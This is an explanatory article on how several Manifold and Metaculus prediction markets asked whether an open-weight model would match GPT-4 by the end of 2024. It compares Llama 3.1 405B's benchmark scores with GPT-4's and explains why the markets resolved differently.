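# The Manifold markets on an open GPT-4-level model by the end of 2024

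## What did the markets ask, and who was asking?

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. In 2023 and 2024, several of its users opened similar questions about whether anyone would be able to download a language model as good as GPT-4 by the end of 2024. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was then the strongest one available. OpenAI kept it on its own servers, so outsiders could send it text and get text back but could not download the model itself.

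On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, and people who answer Yes usually point to it. But the markets did not all end the same way, because their creators had picked different tests and meant different things by "open source". One paid out on Yes in January 2025, and another was cancelled.

### How a Manifold market works

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)*. Anyone can write a question on Manifold, whereas a central team chose the questions on older prediction markets. James Grugett wrote in his introduction to the site on the Effective Altruism Forum that it "aims to be Twitter for prediction markets".

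Users bet in mana (Ṁ), a currency they cannot turn into cash. Each new user gets Ṁ1,000 free, according to Manifold's FAQ. In a Yes/No market, a trader buys shares in one side. A share in the winning side pays Ṁ1 and a share in the losing side pays nothing, so the price of a Yes share can be read as the probability of Yes. If Yes shares cost Ṁ0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, the trader expects to make 0.60 − 0.50 = Ṁ0.10 on each share, and buying them pushes the price up towards Ṁ0.60. If enough people do this, each with some information of their own, the price should settle near the group's best guess.

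Traders can bet without waiting for someone to take the other side. An automated market maker, a formula backed by a pool of mana, always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The fee the creator pays to open the market provides the initial pool. When the pool is small, a single bet can move the price a lot.

The creator also decides whether the market resolves to Yes, No or a percentage in between. Manifold lets creators use their own judgement, and its moderators overturn a ruling only in exceptional circumstances. Under the site's current rules, only moderators and staff can cancel a market, which Manifold labels N/A. Bettors then get their mana back, and anyone who had sold shares at a profit loses that profit.

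This arrangement allows questions that no formula could settle, such as the FAQ's example of whether the creator will enjoy the Metaverse. It also means that traders bet partly on the event and partly on how the creator will interpret their own wording. A commenter on *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, a market by the user MarlonK, asked, "Is this market just a bet on how this question will get answered?"

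### Open weights and open source

Training a language model produces a file of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Anyone with the file, a program to run it and enough computing power can use the model and train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the file, and closed if outsiders can reach it only through a service, as with GPT-4.

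"Open source" is an older and stricter term from programming. The definition most programmers accept requires the source code to be public and the licence to let anyone use, change and pass on the software for any purpose. It is much less clear how this applies to language models, because the source might include the code that trained the model or the text it learned from. A trader on MarlonK's market pointed out that copyright prevents companies from publishing their training data, so a definition that included the data would guarantee a No.

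In 2023 many people who wrote about AI used the term "open source" loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applied it to any model that its developer makes freely and publicly available, without setting precise licence requirements. The creator of *When will an open-source LLM be released …* (an LLM is a large language model) wanted both the code and the weights to be public, under any licence. A commenter on *When will GPT-4 be open-sourced?* cared only about being able to buy a few H100s, the Nvidia chips used for such models, and run GPT-4 at home. MarlonK required a public "codebase" but never explained what that meant for a language model.

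### Why GPT-4, and how anyone could tell

According to *GPT4All* (2023), a paper on a family of small models that people can run themselves, OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contained virtually nothing about the model's design, hardware, training data or training method. Earlier that month, someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak gave developers who disliked OpenAI's secrecy a model to build on, and several groups almost immediately began fine-tuning LLaMA into alternatives to GPT-4.

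Even closed models from GPT-4's competitors took a year to catch up. In March 2024 the programmer Simon Willison listed several new models that he thought could rival GPT-4, up from none a month earlier. He was disappointed that none of them had open weights.

GPT-4's level was fixed in March 2023, so it gets easier to match as the whole field improves. A forecaster made this point in late 2023 about Mistral, a French company that had promised an open model at GPT-4's level during 2024. The forecaster argued that Mistral would by then be matching a model more than a year old, and that following a leader is easier than setting a new frontier. This forecast became the basis of another Manifold question. Someone could therefore expect a Yes on the GPT-4 markets and still expect closed models to stay ahead. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI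 model on January 1*, asked about the current frontier, which keeps moving, on Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit probabilities without betting.

The next difficulty was measurement. "As good as GPT-4" has no natural meaning, and the creators who chose a test chose different ones.

The user oldmacdonald (shown as @mattt in the comments) chose MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. The score to reach in *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* was GPT-4's 86.4%. The exam is easy to run and gives one clear number. But its questions are public, and a model trained on them can score well without having learned much else, a problem researchers call contamination. A commenter objected that a small model, with 13 billion weights, had already "beaten" GPT-4 this way, and asked whether such a score would count.

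FedorShabashev's market, *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating …*, used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Chatbot Arena turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model rated d points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, leaving ties aside. Equal ratings mean 50%, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of 47 models, uses the same leaderboard's ratings, under its later name LMArena, to track the best open and closed models over time. Models can't easily win votes by memorising answers, but the votes measure what visitors like, and visitors can like a wrong answer.

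A third creator, with the handle "Elon", used AlpacaEval, in which a language model acts as judge, comparing a model's answers with those of a reference model. The model's win rate is how often the judge prefers its answers. In *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4 …*, an open model had to come within one percentage point of GPT-4's win rate under at least one of the judges AlpacaEval offers. Allowing any judge made the criterion easier to meet, since a model can fail with one and pass with another.

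A user called tk asked only about Meta, in *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4 …*, and used the average score on three tests: MMLU; ARC, a set of school science questions; and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. MarlonK promised to name some benchmarks later.

It was also somewhat unclear which GPT-4 the markets referred to, because OpenAI kept releasing new versions under the same name. The comments on both FedorShabashev's market and Elon's include the question "Which GPT-4?"

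### The questions

A user named DanielKokotajlo created the market that fits the event most directly, "GPT4 or better model available for download by EOY 2024?" The name matches that of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024. Searches for the market's page turn up nothing, so its criteria, size and ruling remain unknown. After oldmacdonald explained, under his own market, what would count as open source, DanielKokotajlo replied that the two questions were "pretty much equivalent", and oldmacdonald agreed. The exchange is good evidence of what both had in mind but no evidence of how DanielKokotajlo's market ended, since two creators can agree on the spirit of a question and still rule differently on a borderline model.

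Metaculus had two similar questions. In question 19019, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable …*, which opened on 28 September 2023, forecasters predicted whether a match for the "original GPT-4" would be "widely available for download" before 2025. That wording avoids both the dispute over "open source" and the doubt about which version of GPT-4 counts. Question 16592, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4 …*, had a deadline two years later.

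| Question | Creator | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4 or better model available for download by EOY 2024? | DanielKokotajlo | – | – |
| Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024? | MarlonK | 73 | Ṁ24,000 |
| Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024? | oldmacdonald | – | – |
| Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4 … | Elon | – | – |
| Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating … | FedorShabashev | 40 | Ṁ8,503 |
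| Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4 … | tk | 22 | Ṁ1,035 |
| Metaculus 19019 | – | 108 forecasters | no betting |
| Metaculus 16592 | – | 63 forecasters | no betting |

A dash means no figure or name is available, and an ellipsis marks a title cut short. "Elon" is a username, and nothing connects the market with Elon Musk.

Manifold had other markets on open models and GPT-4, so none of these should be called "the" market on the subject. One of the others had a deadline of June 2024, and another was on whether a model as capable as GPT-4 would run on a single gaming graphics card by March 2025.

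The markets were also small. Total trading volume on MarlonK's market equals the free allowance of 24 new users, even though volume can count the same mana more than once. On tk's market, volume barely exceeds the allowance of one new user, and the most successful trader made Ṁ136. Prices in markets this small reflect the opinions of a few dozen interested people, some of whom may have cared very little about losing.

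However, some of them may have known a lot. In *Chat GPT-4 is already here!!*, a post about earlier markets on GPT-4's release date, a Manifold employee described meeting people at San Francisco social events who claimed to be trading on inside information. One had bet everything on a certain launch date and lost when the launch slipped. These are anecdotes about different markets, but they suggest that Manifold's AI questions attracted people close to the industry.

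### Why people wanted to know

Most of the creators gave no reason for asking. Oldmacdonald gave one after a trader asked whether a model would count if hackers stole it and shared it online. Oldmacdonald answered that it would, and so would a model released only to researchers. Oldmacdonald conceded that programmers use "open source" differently, but said this question was about "malicious use and proliferation potential". The broad definition fits that concern, because a licence won't stop someone who wants to misuse a model.

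Seger and colleagues set out the argument behind this worry in the same year. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, block users and repair faults, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to stop them. They can also fine-tune the model to give it dangerous abilities that it lacked at release, so the developer's safety tests no longer show what the model in circulation can do. The developer cannot recall the model. It can publish a corrected version, but people who want to misuse the model have the most reason to keep the old one.

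Openness usually makes ordinary software safer, because many people look for flaws and the fixes spread. Seger and colleagues doubted this would hold for very capable models. Flaws in a model take a long time to study and are often hard to fix, and a fix may never reach the products that others have built on the model. They most feared help with biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

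They also took seriously the benefits of publishing a model's weights, which lets outside researchers examine the model, speeds up progress, and gives a few large companies less control over the technology. They wrote that open release had so far done substantially more good than harm for most software and most AI. For models too dangerous to publish, they proposed pursuing the same benefits by other means, such as releasing the model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. They admitted that these substitutes have shortcomings. An auditor with special access still depends on the company's permission, which is a large part of what advocates of openness object to.

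The paper gives less support than one might expect for treating GPT-4's level as the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023, including GPT-4, were arguably still below the threshold for the most extreme harms, and they were concerned about later ones. GPT-4's level was a convenient mark for measuring how fast capabilities spread, but nobody had shown that it was dangerous. A score of 86.4% on MMLU is good evidence of what a model knows, but weak evidence of how far it would help someone build a weapon.

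The AI risk consultancy Gladstone was less cautious. Its survey of the field described open models as lagging the frontier by less than a year in some cases, and called the result an "irreversible proliferation of increasingly weaponizable AI systems". On that view, the harm had already begun, and a Yes resolution on the GPT-4 markets would only mark another step in that proliferation.

Many people hoped for a Yes. MarlonK introduced the question with praise for "collaborative and transparent development". *GPT4All* complained that GPT-4 refused a wide variety of requests, and called for models that people could inspect and run themselves. oldmacdonald feared that criminals would get the weights of such models.

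## How did the odds move, and did Llama 3.1 405B reach GPT-4's level?

Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and better on some tests. It also came close to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The markets' odds are harder to trace because few records of them survive.

### From GPT-4 to Llama 3.1

In 2023 developers of open models were still trying to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model than GPT-4. Meta released Llama 2 that summer, with 70 billion weights in its largest version. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives Llama 2 a score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral released a stronger open model, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023.

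Closed models reached GPT-4's class first. The four rivals Willison listed in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (2024) came out within three weeks: Google's Gemini 1.5 on 15 February, Mistral Large on 26 February, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 4 March and Inflection-2.5 on 7 March. He wasn't sure Mistral Large quite equalled GPT-4, but people he knew who tested models closely thought Claude 3 Opus was clearly better than GPT-4. Mistral had promised an open model but kept Mistral Large closed.

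Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. According to LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024), the 70B model rose to the top of the English Chatbot Arena leaderboard within three weeks. Visitors ranked it on a par with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, then checked whether easy prompts or a few over-represented users explained the result.

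Nvidia published Nemotron-4 340B before Meta released its largest model. A trader on Manifold's AlpacaEval market bought Ṁ500 of Yes and argued that Nemotron should already settle the question if the question referred to the original GPT-4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the series, lists Nemotron at 82.6% on MMLU, below the original GPT-4's 86.4%, and at 73.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, above GPT-4's 67.0%.

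Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, calling it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, agreed that it was "benchmarking in that GPT-4+ class". Metaculus lists the same day as the resolution date of question 19019, which resolved Yes. Mistral then announced Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights and performed about as well as Meta's model on a number of tests, according to *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

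### The prices that survive

Searches found no price from before the release for any Manifold market with an end-of-2024 deadline, so it is unknown how those odds moved. The prices below come from related questions or from after the release. For a closed market, Manifold shows the last traded price.

| Question | Chance | Date of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Any group has a GPT-4 competitor by October 2023 | 2% | last trade |
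| Google's Gemini is better than GPT-4 on release | about 82% | 2023 |
| An open model is as good as GPT-4 by June 2024 | 12% | last trade |
| Metaculus 19019 | 99% | last forecast |
| An open model passes GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena by the end of 2024 | 94% | September 2024 |
| Open-source AI is "unbeatable" by the end of 2025 | 12% | September 2024 |
| The first better open model arrives in the second half of 2024 | 88% | January 2025 |
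| An open model matches GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by the end of 2024 | 83% | January 2025 |

The 2023 prices come from markets on GPT-4's rivals in general. The 2% is from Accrue's *hyperion*, a page that lists one Manifold user's markets. Traders did expect Google to catch up soon. According to the newsletter *AI #27*, they gave an 82% chance that Gemini would be released that year and a similar chance that it would be better than GPT-4.

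The 12% for June 2024 comes closest to showing the odds on open models before Llama 3.1. It appears among the related questions listed beside JonEzeiza's "when" market in a copy archived in January 2025. If people were still trading on the June question after April, Llama 3's high rank on Chatbot Arena had not convinced them, or they didn't expect it to convince the market's creator. But the last trade may predate Llama 3.

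By September 2024, FedorShabashev's market stood at 94%. That same month, 301 traders gave only 12% to another Manifold market, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had made that prediction in October 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, was to judge at the end of 2025 whether open models were decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. The two prices are compatible, since traders could believe that an open model had caught up with GPT-4 and still doubt that open models would overtake later closed ones.

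The prices from January 2025 look odd, since by then everyone could see what had come out in 2024. Traders were probably still unsure how the creators would rule. JonEzeiza's market also had only seven traders and a total volume of Ṁ649, so there was little reason for anyone to correct its price.

The 94% isn't strong evidence of good forecasting, because Llama 3.1 405B had been out for weeks by then and the question was easy. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and lower is better. If the answer is Yes, a forecast of 94% scores (0.94 − 1)² = 0.0036, which is close to perfect, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

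Even a 94% from early 2024 would prove little, because a single Yes isn't enough to distinguish an accurate forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose the true chance at that time was 70%. After a Yes, a trader who had said 70% would have a squared error of 0.09, while an overconfident trader who had said 94% would have a lower error of 0.0036. Over many questions of this kind, the overconfident trader would do worse, with an average error of 0.7 × 0.0036 + 0.3 × 0.8836 ≈ 0.27, against 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for the trader who said 70%.

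### What Meta built, and what it takes to run

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2 required. Meta used up to about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The design barely changed from Llama 2, and Meta credits the improvement mainly to better, more varied data and larger scale.

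Meta also made its own forecast. It trained small models with compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and worked out how the best model size grew with the budget. At the full budget, the trend pointed to a model with 402 billion weights. Before training the big model, Meta used the small models and the older Llama 2 series to predict the big model's score on ARC Challenge, and the prediction was only slightly too low. Some people at Meta therefore had much better information than the public about the coming model, though there is no evidence that any of them traded on it.

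Downloading the model is easier than running it. At the usual precision each weight takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill about 810 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory on its chips, so Meta needed two such servers. Meta then stored much of the model at one byte per weight, which let it fit on a single server. At first this version occasionally produced corrupted answers, a fault that its high benchmark scores didn't reveal and that Meta had to fix.

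So the commenter who hoped to run GPT-4 at home on a few H100s would need eight of them. Traders doubted that ordinary hardware would soon be enough. In the copy from January 2025, Manifold's question about a single gaming graphics card stood at 31%. The smaller Llama models need much less hardware, and Willison had already run a 70B model on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory.

Meta also tested for the kind of misuse that worried oldmacdonald. It asked teams to plan a chemical or biological attack, some with only internet access and others with Llama 3 as well. Experts who scored the plans found no significant improvement from the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but Meta ran the study itself, and a model could help an attacker in ways other than improving the plan.

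### Against the GPT-4 of March 2023

Meta's paper includes scores for both the base model, which had only its initial training on text, and the assistant, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. The table lists them beside the original GPT-4's published scores and Meta's figures for two later versions of GPT-4.

| Test (% correct) | Original GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B, base | Llama 3.1 405B, finished | GPT-4, January 2024 | GPT-4o |
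|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.0 | 89.0 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 96.3 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| DROP (reading) | 80.9 | 84.8 | – | – | – |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 87.5 | 82.2 | – | – | – |

The base model scored lower than the original GPT-4 on five of the six tests. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Meta estimates the 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the score and N is the number of questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the margin for a score of 61% is about 7.5 points, which is larger than the gap between the two models.

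The finished version of Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 in all four available comparisons. It is also the fairer version to compare, since the GPT-4 that OpenAI sold was a finished assistant. The test conditions do not match exactly, though, and the number of worked examples in the prompt varies.

Llama 3.1 405B's lead over GPT-4 on MMLU is small. Matuschak's *LLaMa*, notes from the day of the release, put it at two points, using a score of 88.6% that the model got by reasoning step by step with no examples. Under the standard MMLU conditions, with five examples and no step-by-step reasoning, it scored 87.3%, which reduces the lead to 0.9 points. Differences of this size can come from how the exam is run. Meta's figure for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 is lower than OpenAI's for the original. *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's model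 at 85% and GPT-4o at 84%. By those figures, both would miss oldmacdonald's bar.

HumanEval has the opposite problem. Llama 3.1 405B beat the original GPT-4 by 22 points, but as Matuschak noted, even the version with 8 billion weights beat it by 5.6, and hardly anyone would call that small model GPT-4's equal. By mid-2024 developers had become very good at training models for short programming problems, so a high score on them was weaker evidence of a model's general ability.

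Meta also checked for contamination by searching its training data for runs of eight tokens that appear in the test questions. On GSM8K it found overlap for 41% of the questions but estimated that this added only 1.3 points to the score. On HellaSwag, one of the three tests in tk's market, the overlap was 85% and the estimated gain was 14.3 points. For MMLU and HumanEval, whose scores people quote most, the method flagged so many questions that Meta could not estimate a gain, so contamination may still have inflated those scores.

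WeirdML avoids much of this. It tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks that they solve by writing programs, with five attempts in each run. Its makers ran old and new models on the same tasks and report in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* that Llama 3.1 405B was the open model that finally replicated GPT-4's ability. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because earlier versions could not take in enough text. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4, since the test is obscure and neither Meta nor OpenAI ran it.

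Other open models also passed the original GPT-4. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a language model compares a model's answers to 500 requests with those of GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version, and scores them from 0 to 1, where a draw should be near 0.5. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of the smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.715, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.668, the same as GPT-4o. Language models have biases as judges, but both scores are well above 0.5.

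### Against GPT-4o

By July 2024 the original GPT-4 was no longer the leading model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares Meta's finished model, Llama 3.1 405B, with later versions on 16 tests. Llama beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14 of them, tied on one and lost on one. It beat GPT-4o on nine and lost on seven, usually by less than three points. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included, it led or tied for first on seven. *The State of the Art Is Open* cautions that two of those seven are not directly comparable, because the prompts differed.

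Meta also asked people to compare answers to about 7,000 prompts, most of them hard, which it had kept from the teams building Llama 3.1 405B. They rated the model roughly level with the January 2024 version of GPT-4. It did better in longer conversations about reasoning and code, and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. The results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed. Meta admits that tone and length strongly influenced these judgements. This is also the standard complaint about Chatbot Arena.

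Visitors to Chatbot Arena placed the model a little lower. After about a week of voting, it ranked third, level with Gemini Advanced, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o*. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, shared first place, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second. Llama 3.1 405B was therefore fifth if tied models are counted separately. No open model had ranked so high on the overall leaderboard before, and it was ahead of GPT-4 Turbo.

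Epoch AI combines more than 42 benchmarks into one index, on which Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o both score 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Llama ranked second of the 67 models Epoch tracked when it was released. Claude had a larger lead on some of the harder tasks, scoring 18% to Llama's 8% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 31% to 21% on a later version of WeirdML.

Cloutier and colleagues rate Llama 3.1 405B lower, at 86 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, and credit it only with closing the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their score is the average of four tests: GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The best result of the period counts as 100, and they scale the others to it. They ran most of the tests themselves, with software and settings from the time of each release. They also think closed models barely rose above GPT-4 in these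 years, because OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster. If so, GPT-4 itself belongs near the top of their scale, and Llama 3.1 405B fell short of it.

The 9.5-point gap in the average is hard to reconcile with Meta's scores, which put Llama and GPT-4o within about a point of each other on three of the four tests. If those scores were right, Llama would have to trail by more than 30 points on the fourth, TriviaQA. That seems far too much, so SemiAnalysis probably measured lower scores for Llama on the other tests as well. Its scores may be more accurate, since Meta had an interest in its own results. But Epoch AI has no such interest, and its index draws on ten times as many tests, so near-parity with GPT-4o is better supported.

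The disagreement matters less for a question about the end of 2024, because an open model had reached GPT-4's level by then even on Cloutier and colleagues' stricter measure. On that measure, V3, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, scores 94.1, almost the same as GPT-4o.

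## Why did markets on the same event end differently?

Both tk and MarlonK wrote rules that didn't work. tk's rule depended on a test score that Meta didn't report, and MarlonK left a blank for the number of benchmarks. tk came back in January 2025, made a judgement and resolved the market to Yes. MarlonK had apparently stopped answering traders, and that market was cancelled.

The table compares each rule with what Llama 3.1 405B achieved. A dash means that searches found no final ruling.

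| Market | Main requirement | Did Llama 3.1 405B meet it? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| tk | Beat GPT-4's average on three tests | Probably not | Yes |
| MarlonK | Beat GPT-4-1106 on an unstated number of tests, with a public codebase | Unclear | N/A |
| oldmacdonald | Score 86.4% on MMLU | Yes, by Meta's figures | – |
| Elon | Come within one point of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | Depends on which GPT-4 | – |
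| FedorShabashev | Beat GPT-4's rating on Chatbot Arena | Depends on which GPT-4 | – |
| JonEzeiza | Match GPT-4 on three general tests | Probably | – |
| DanielKokotajlo | Be as good as GPT-4 and downloadable | Probably | – |
| Metaculus 19019 | Be as capable as the original GPT-4 and downloadable | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus 16592 | Be "open-source" with GPT-4's capabilities | Depends on "open-source" | Yes |

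### tk's three tests

For tk's Manifold market, a Meta model had to beat the average of three scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4: 95.3% on HellaSwag, 86.4% on MMLU and 96.3% on ARC. These add up to 278.0. The Llama scores that tk cited, 88.6% on MMLU and 96.9% on ARC, add up to 185.5, so the model needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag.

tk could find no HellaSwag score from Meta and no reliable one from anyone else, and thought contamination was the likely reason. So tk left HellaSwag out. Llama had beaten GPT-4 on the other two tests and had a higher rating on Chatbot Arena, which the rule didn't mention, and on that basis tk ruled Yes on 3 January.

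Other people had run HellaSwag on the model, though, and every score was too low. DeepSeek tested the base model for its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and got 89.2%. Neural Magic, a software company that made compressed versions of Llama, reported 90.0% for the base model in *Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-FP8* (2024) and 88.5% for the finished model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The highest score, 92.0%, was half a point short and comes from a table that someone leaked just before the release and Dataconomy (2024) reprinted.

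The comparison also mixed test conditions. OpenAI got the GPT-4 scores in tk's rule with worked examples in the prompt (few-shot), whereas the Llama scores tk cited came from prompts without examples (zero-shot). Meta published a five-example MMLU score of 87.3% for the finished model. With that figure, Llama would have needed 93.8% on HellaSwag to meet the rule. It would have needed 96.7%, more than GPT-4 got, if the base model's scores on MMLU and ARC were used.

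Even without HellaSwag, the result depends on who ran the tests. GPT-4's scores on MMLU and ARC add up to 182.7. Llama's total is almost three points higher by Meta's figures. Neural Magic measured Llama at 87.4% on MMLU with five examples and 95.0% on ARC, for a total of 182.4, just below GPT-4's.

There is also a good argument for tk's side. In the leaked table, GPT-4o scores only 89.1% on HellaSwag, six points below the 95.3% OpenAI reported for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o was probably not that much worse at choosing a sensible next sentence. More likely, OpenAI had run the test in a way that gave higher scores, which made 95.3% an unfair target for anyone who ran it differently. Llama beat GPT-4o in the leaked table, where the conditions were presumably the same for both.

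So tk's ruling was a reasonable answer to the question in the title, but it didn't follow from the written rule. A trader who had calculated the average and bet on No would have had grounds to complain. The only objection in the comments was that the model had open weights but wasn't open source. tk acknowledged that people disagreed about this and counted the model anyway.

### MarlonK's missing number

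MarlonK's Manifold market set three conditions for an open model. It had to beat GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, on "at least X" major benchmarks. AI researchers had to broadly agree that it was better. It also had to be "verifiably open source", with a public codebase.

MarlonK never filled in X, but this might not have mattered much, since Llama 3.1 405B beat the next version of GPT-4, from January 2024, on 14 of Meta's 16 tests. Agreement among researchers was harder to establish. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that people who compared answers rated Llama about level with the January version, which supports "as good as GPT-4" better than it supports "superior".

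The traders mostly argued about the codebase. One linked to the standard definition of open-source software and asked whether MarlonK meant that or just "available". Another asked whether releasing only the weights for download, as Mistral had done with one model, would count. Someone else advised against counting it, because nobody can run weights without other software. No reply from MarlonK appears under any of these questions, and a trader who had asked about Llama 3 concluded that the creator was inactive.

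After Llama 3.1 came out, one trader expected the market to resolve Yes if Llama counted as open source. A second trader replied that the rule plainly required a public codebase. A Manifold moderator agreed that this was a strong case for No and bought Ṁ250 of No shares, but stressed that they were speaking as a trader, not as a moderator. The second trader then placed an order for Ṁ2,000 of No, explaining that they had been hedging in case the moderators read the rule differently. Someone later argued for Yes on the grounds that Meta had published its training code and that the code for running the model had always been public.

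By this stage the price had less to do with language models than with the ruling. In January 2025, after the deadline, it stood at 76% on Manifold. For a Yes, the model had to be good enough and whoever ruled had to accept it as open source, so

P(Yes) = P(good enough) × P(accepted as open source, if good enough).

A trader who was 95% sure that Llama was good enough and 80% sure that it would pass as open source would arrive at 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. So would a trader with the two numbers swapped. We can't tell from the price which view the traders held, but the comments suggest that they mostly doubted whether Llama would be ruled open source.

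The possibility of cancellation makes the price even harder to interpret. Cancellation returns a bettor's stake, so a trader can ignore it when pricing a share. The fair price of a Yes share is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Someone who put Yes at 38%, No at 12% and cancellation at 50% would also pay 0.38 / 0.50 = Ṁ0.76. Anyone who read that price as a 76% chance of Yes would have doubled the trader's actual estimate of 38%.

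The N/A ruling came on 9 May, probably in 2025. Manifold shows no year, but the market was still unresolved in January 2025, so the ruling can't have been earlier than that May. A moderator or staff member probably made it, since MarlonK seemed to be inactive and, under Manifold's current rules, only moderators and staff can cancel a market. Cancellation was fair because any other ruling would have required a stranger to choose X after everyone had seen the scores.

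### How to beat GPT-4 with a small model

Oldmacdonald's Manifold market had a much clearer rule, which required a score of at least 86.4% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 405B passed with the 87.3% that Meta reported, and Neural Magic's figure of 87.4% supports this. Anyone who insisted on testing the base model would have had to wait until December 2024, when DeepSeek reported 87.1% for the base version of V3 and 84.4% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B.

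A model much weaker than GPT-4 could satisfy this rule. The trader who raised this problem cited *Catch me if you can!* by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, which announced models with 13 billion weights that reached GPT-4's level on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They built these models to show that benchmark scores can mislead.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), the researchers had a strong language model reword each test question without changing its meaning. For example, one maths problem begins with Janet's ducks, which "lay 16 eggs per day". In the reworded version they "produce 16 eggs each day", and the numbers and the answer stay the same. A program then checked whether the new wording shared long runs of text with the original, and if it did, the language model tried again. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on the reworded questions,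 going through the MMLU set 16 times.

| Test | Small model before | After training on reworded questions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, reworded questions and options | 54.8 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| MMLU, reworded questions only | 54.8 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 67.0 |

The HumanEval experiment used CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming. Translating the questions also worked, as a model trained on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions, with the answer options unchanged, scored 93.7% on a test in English.

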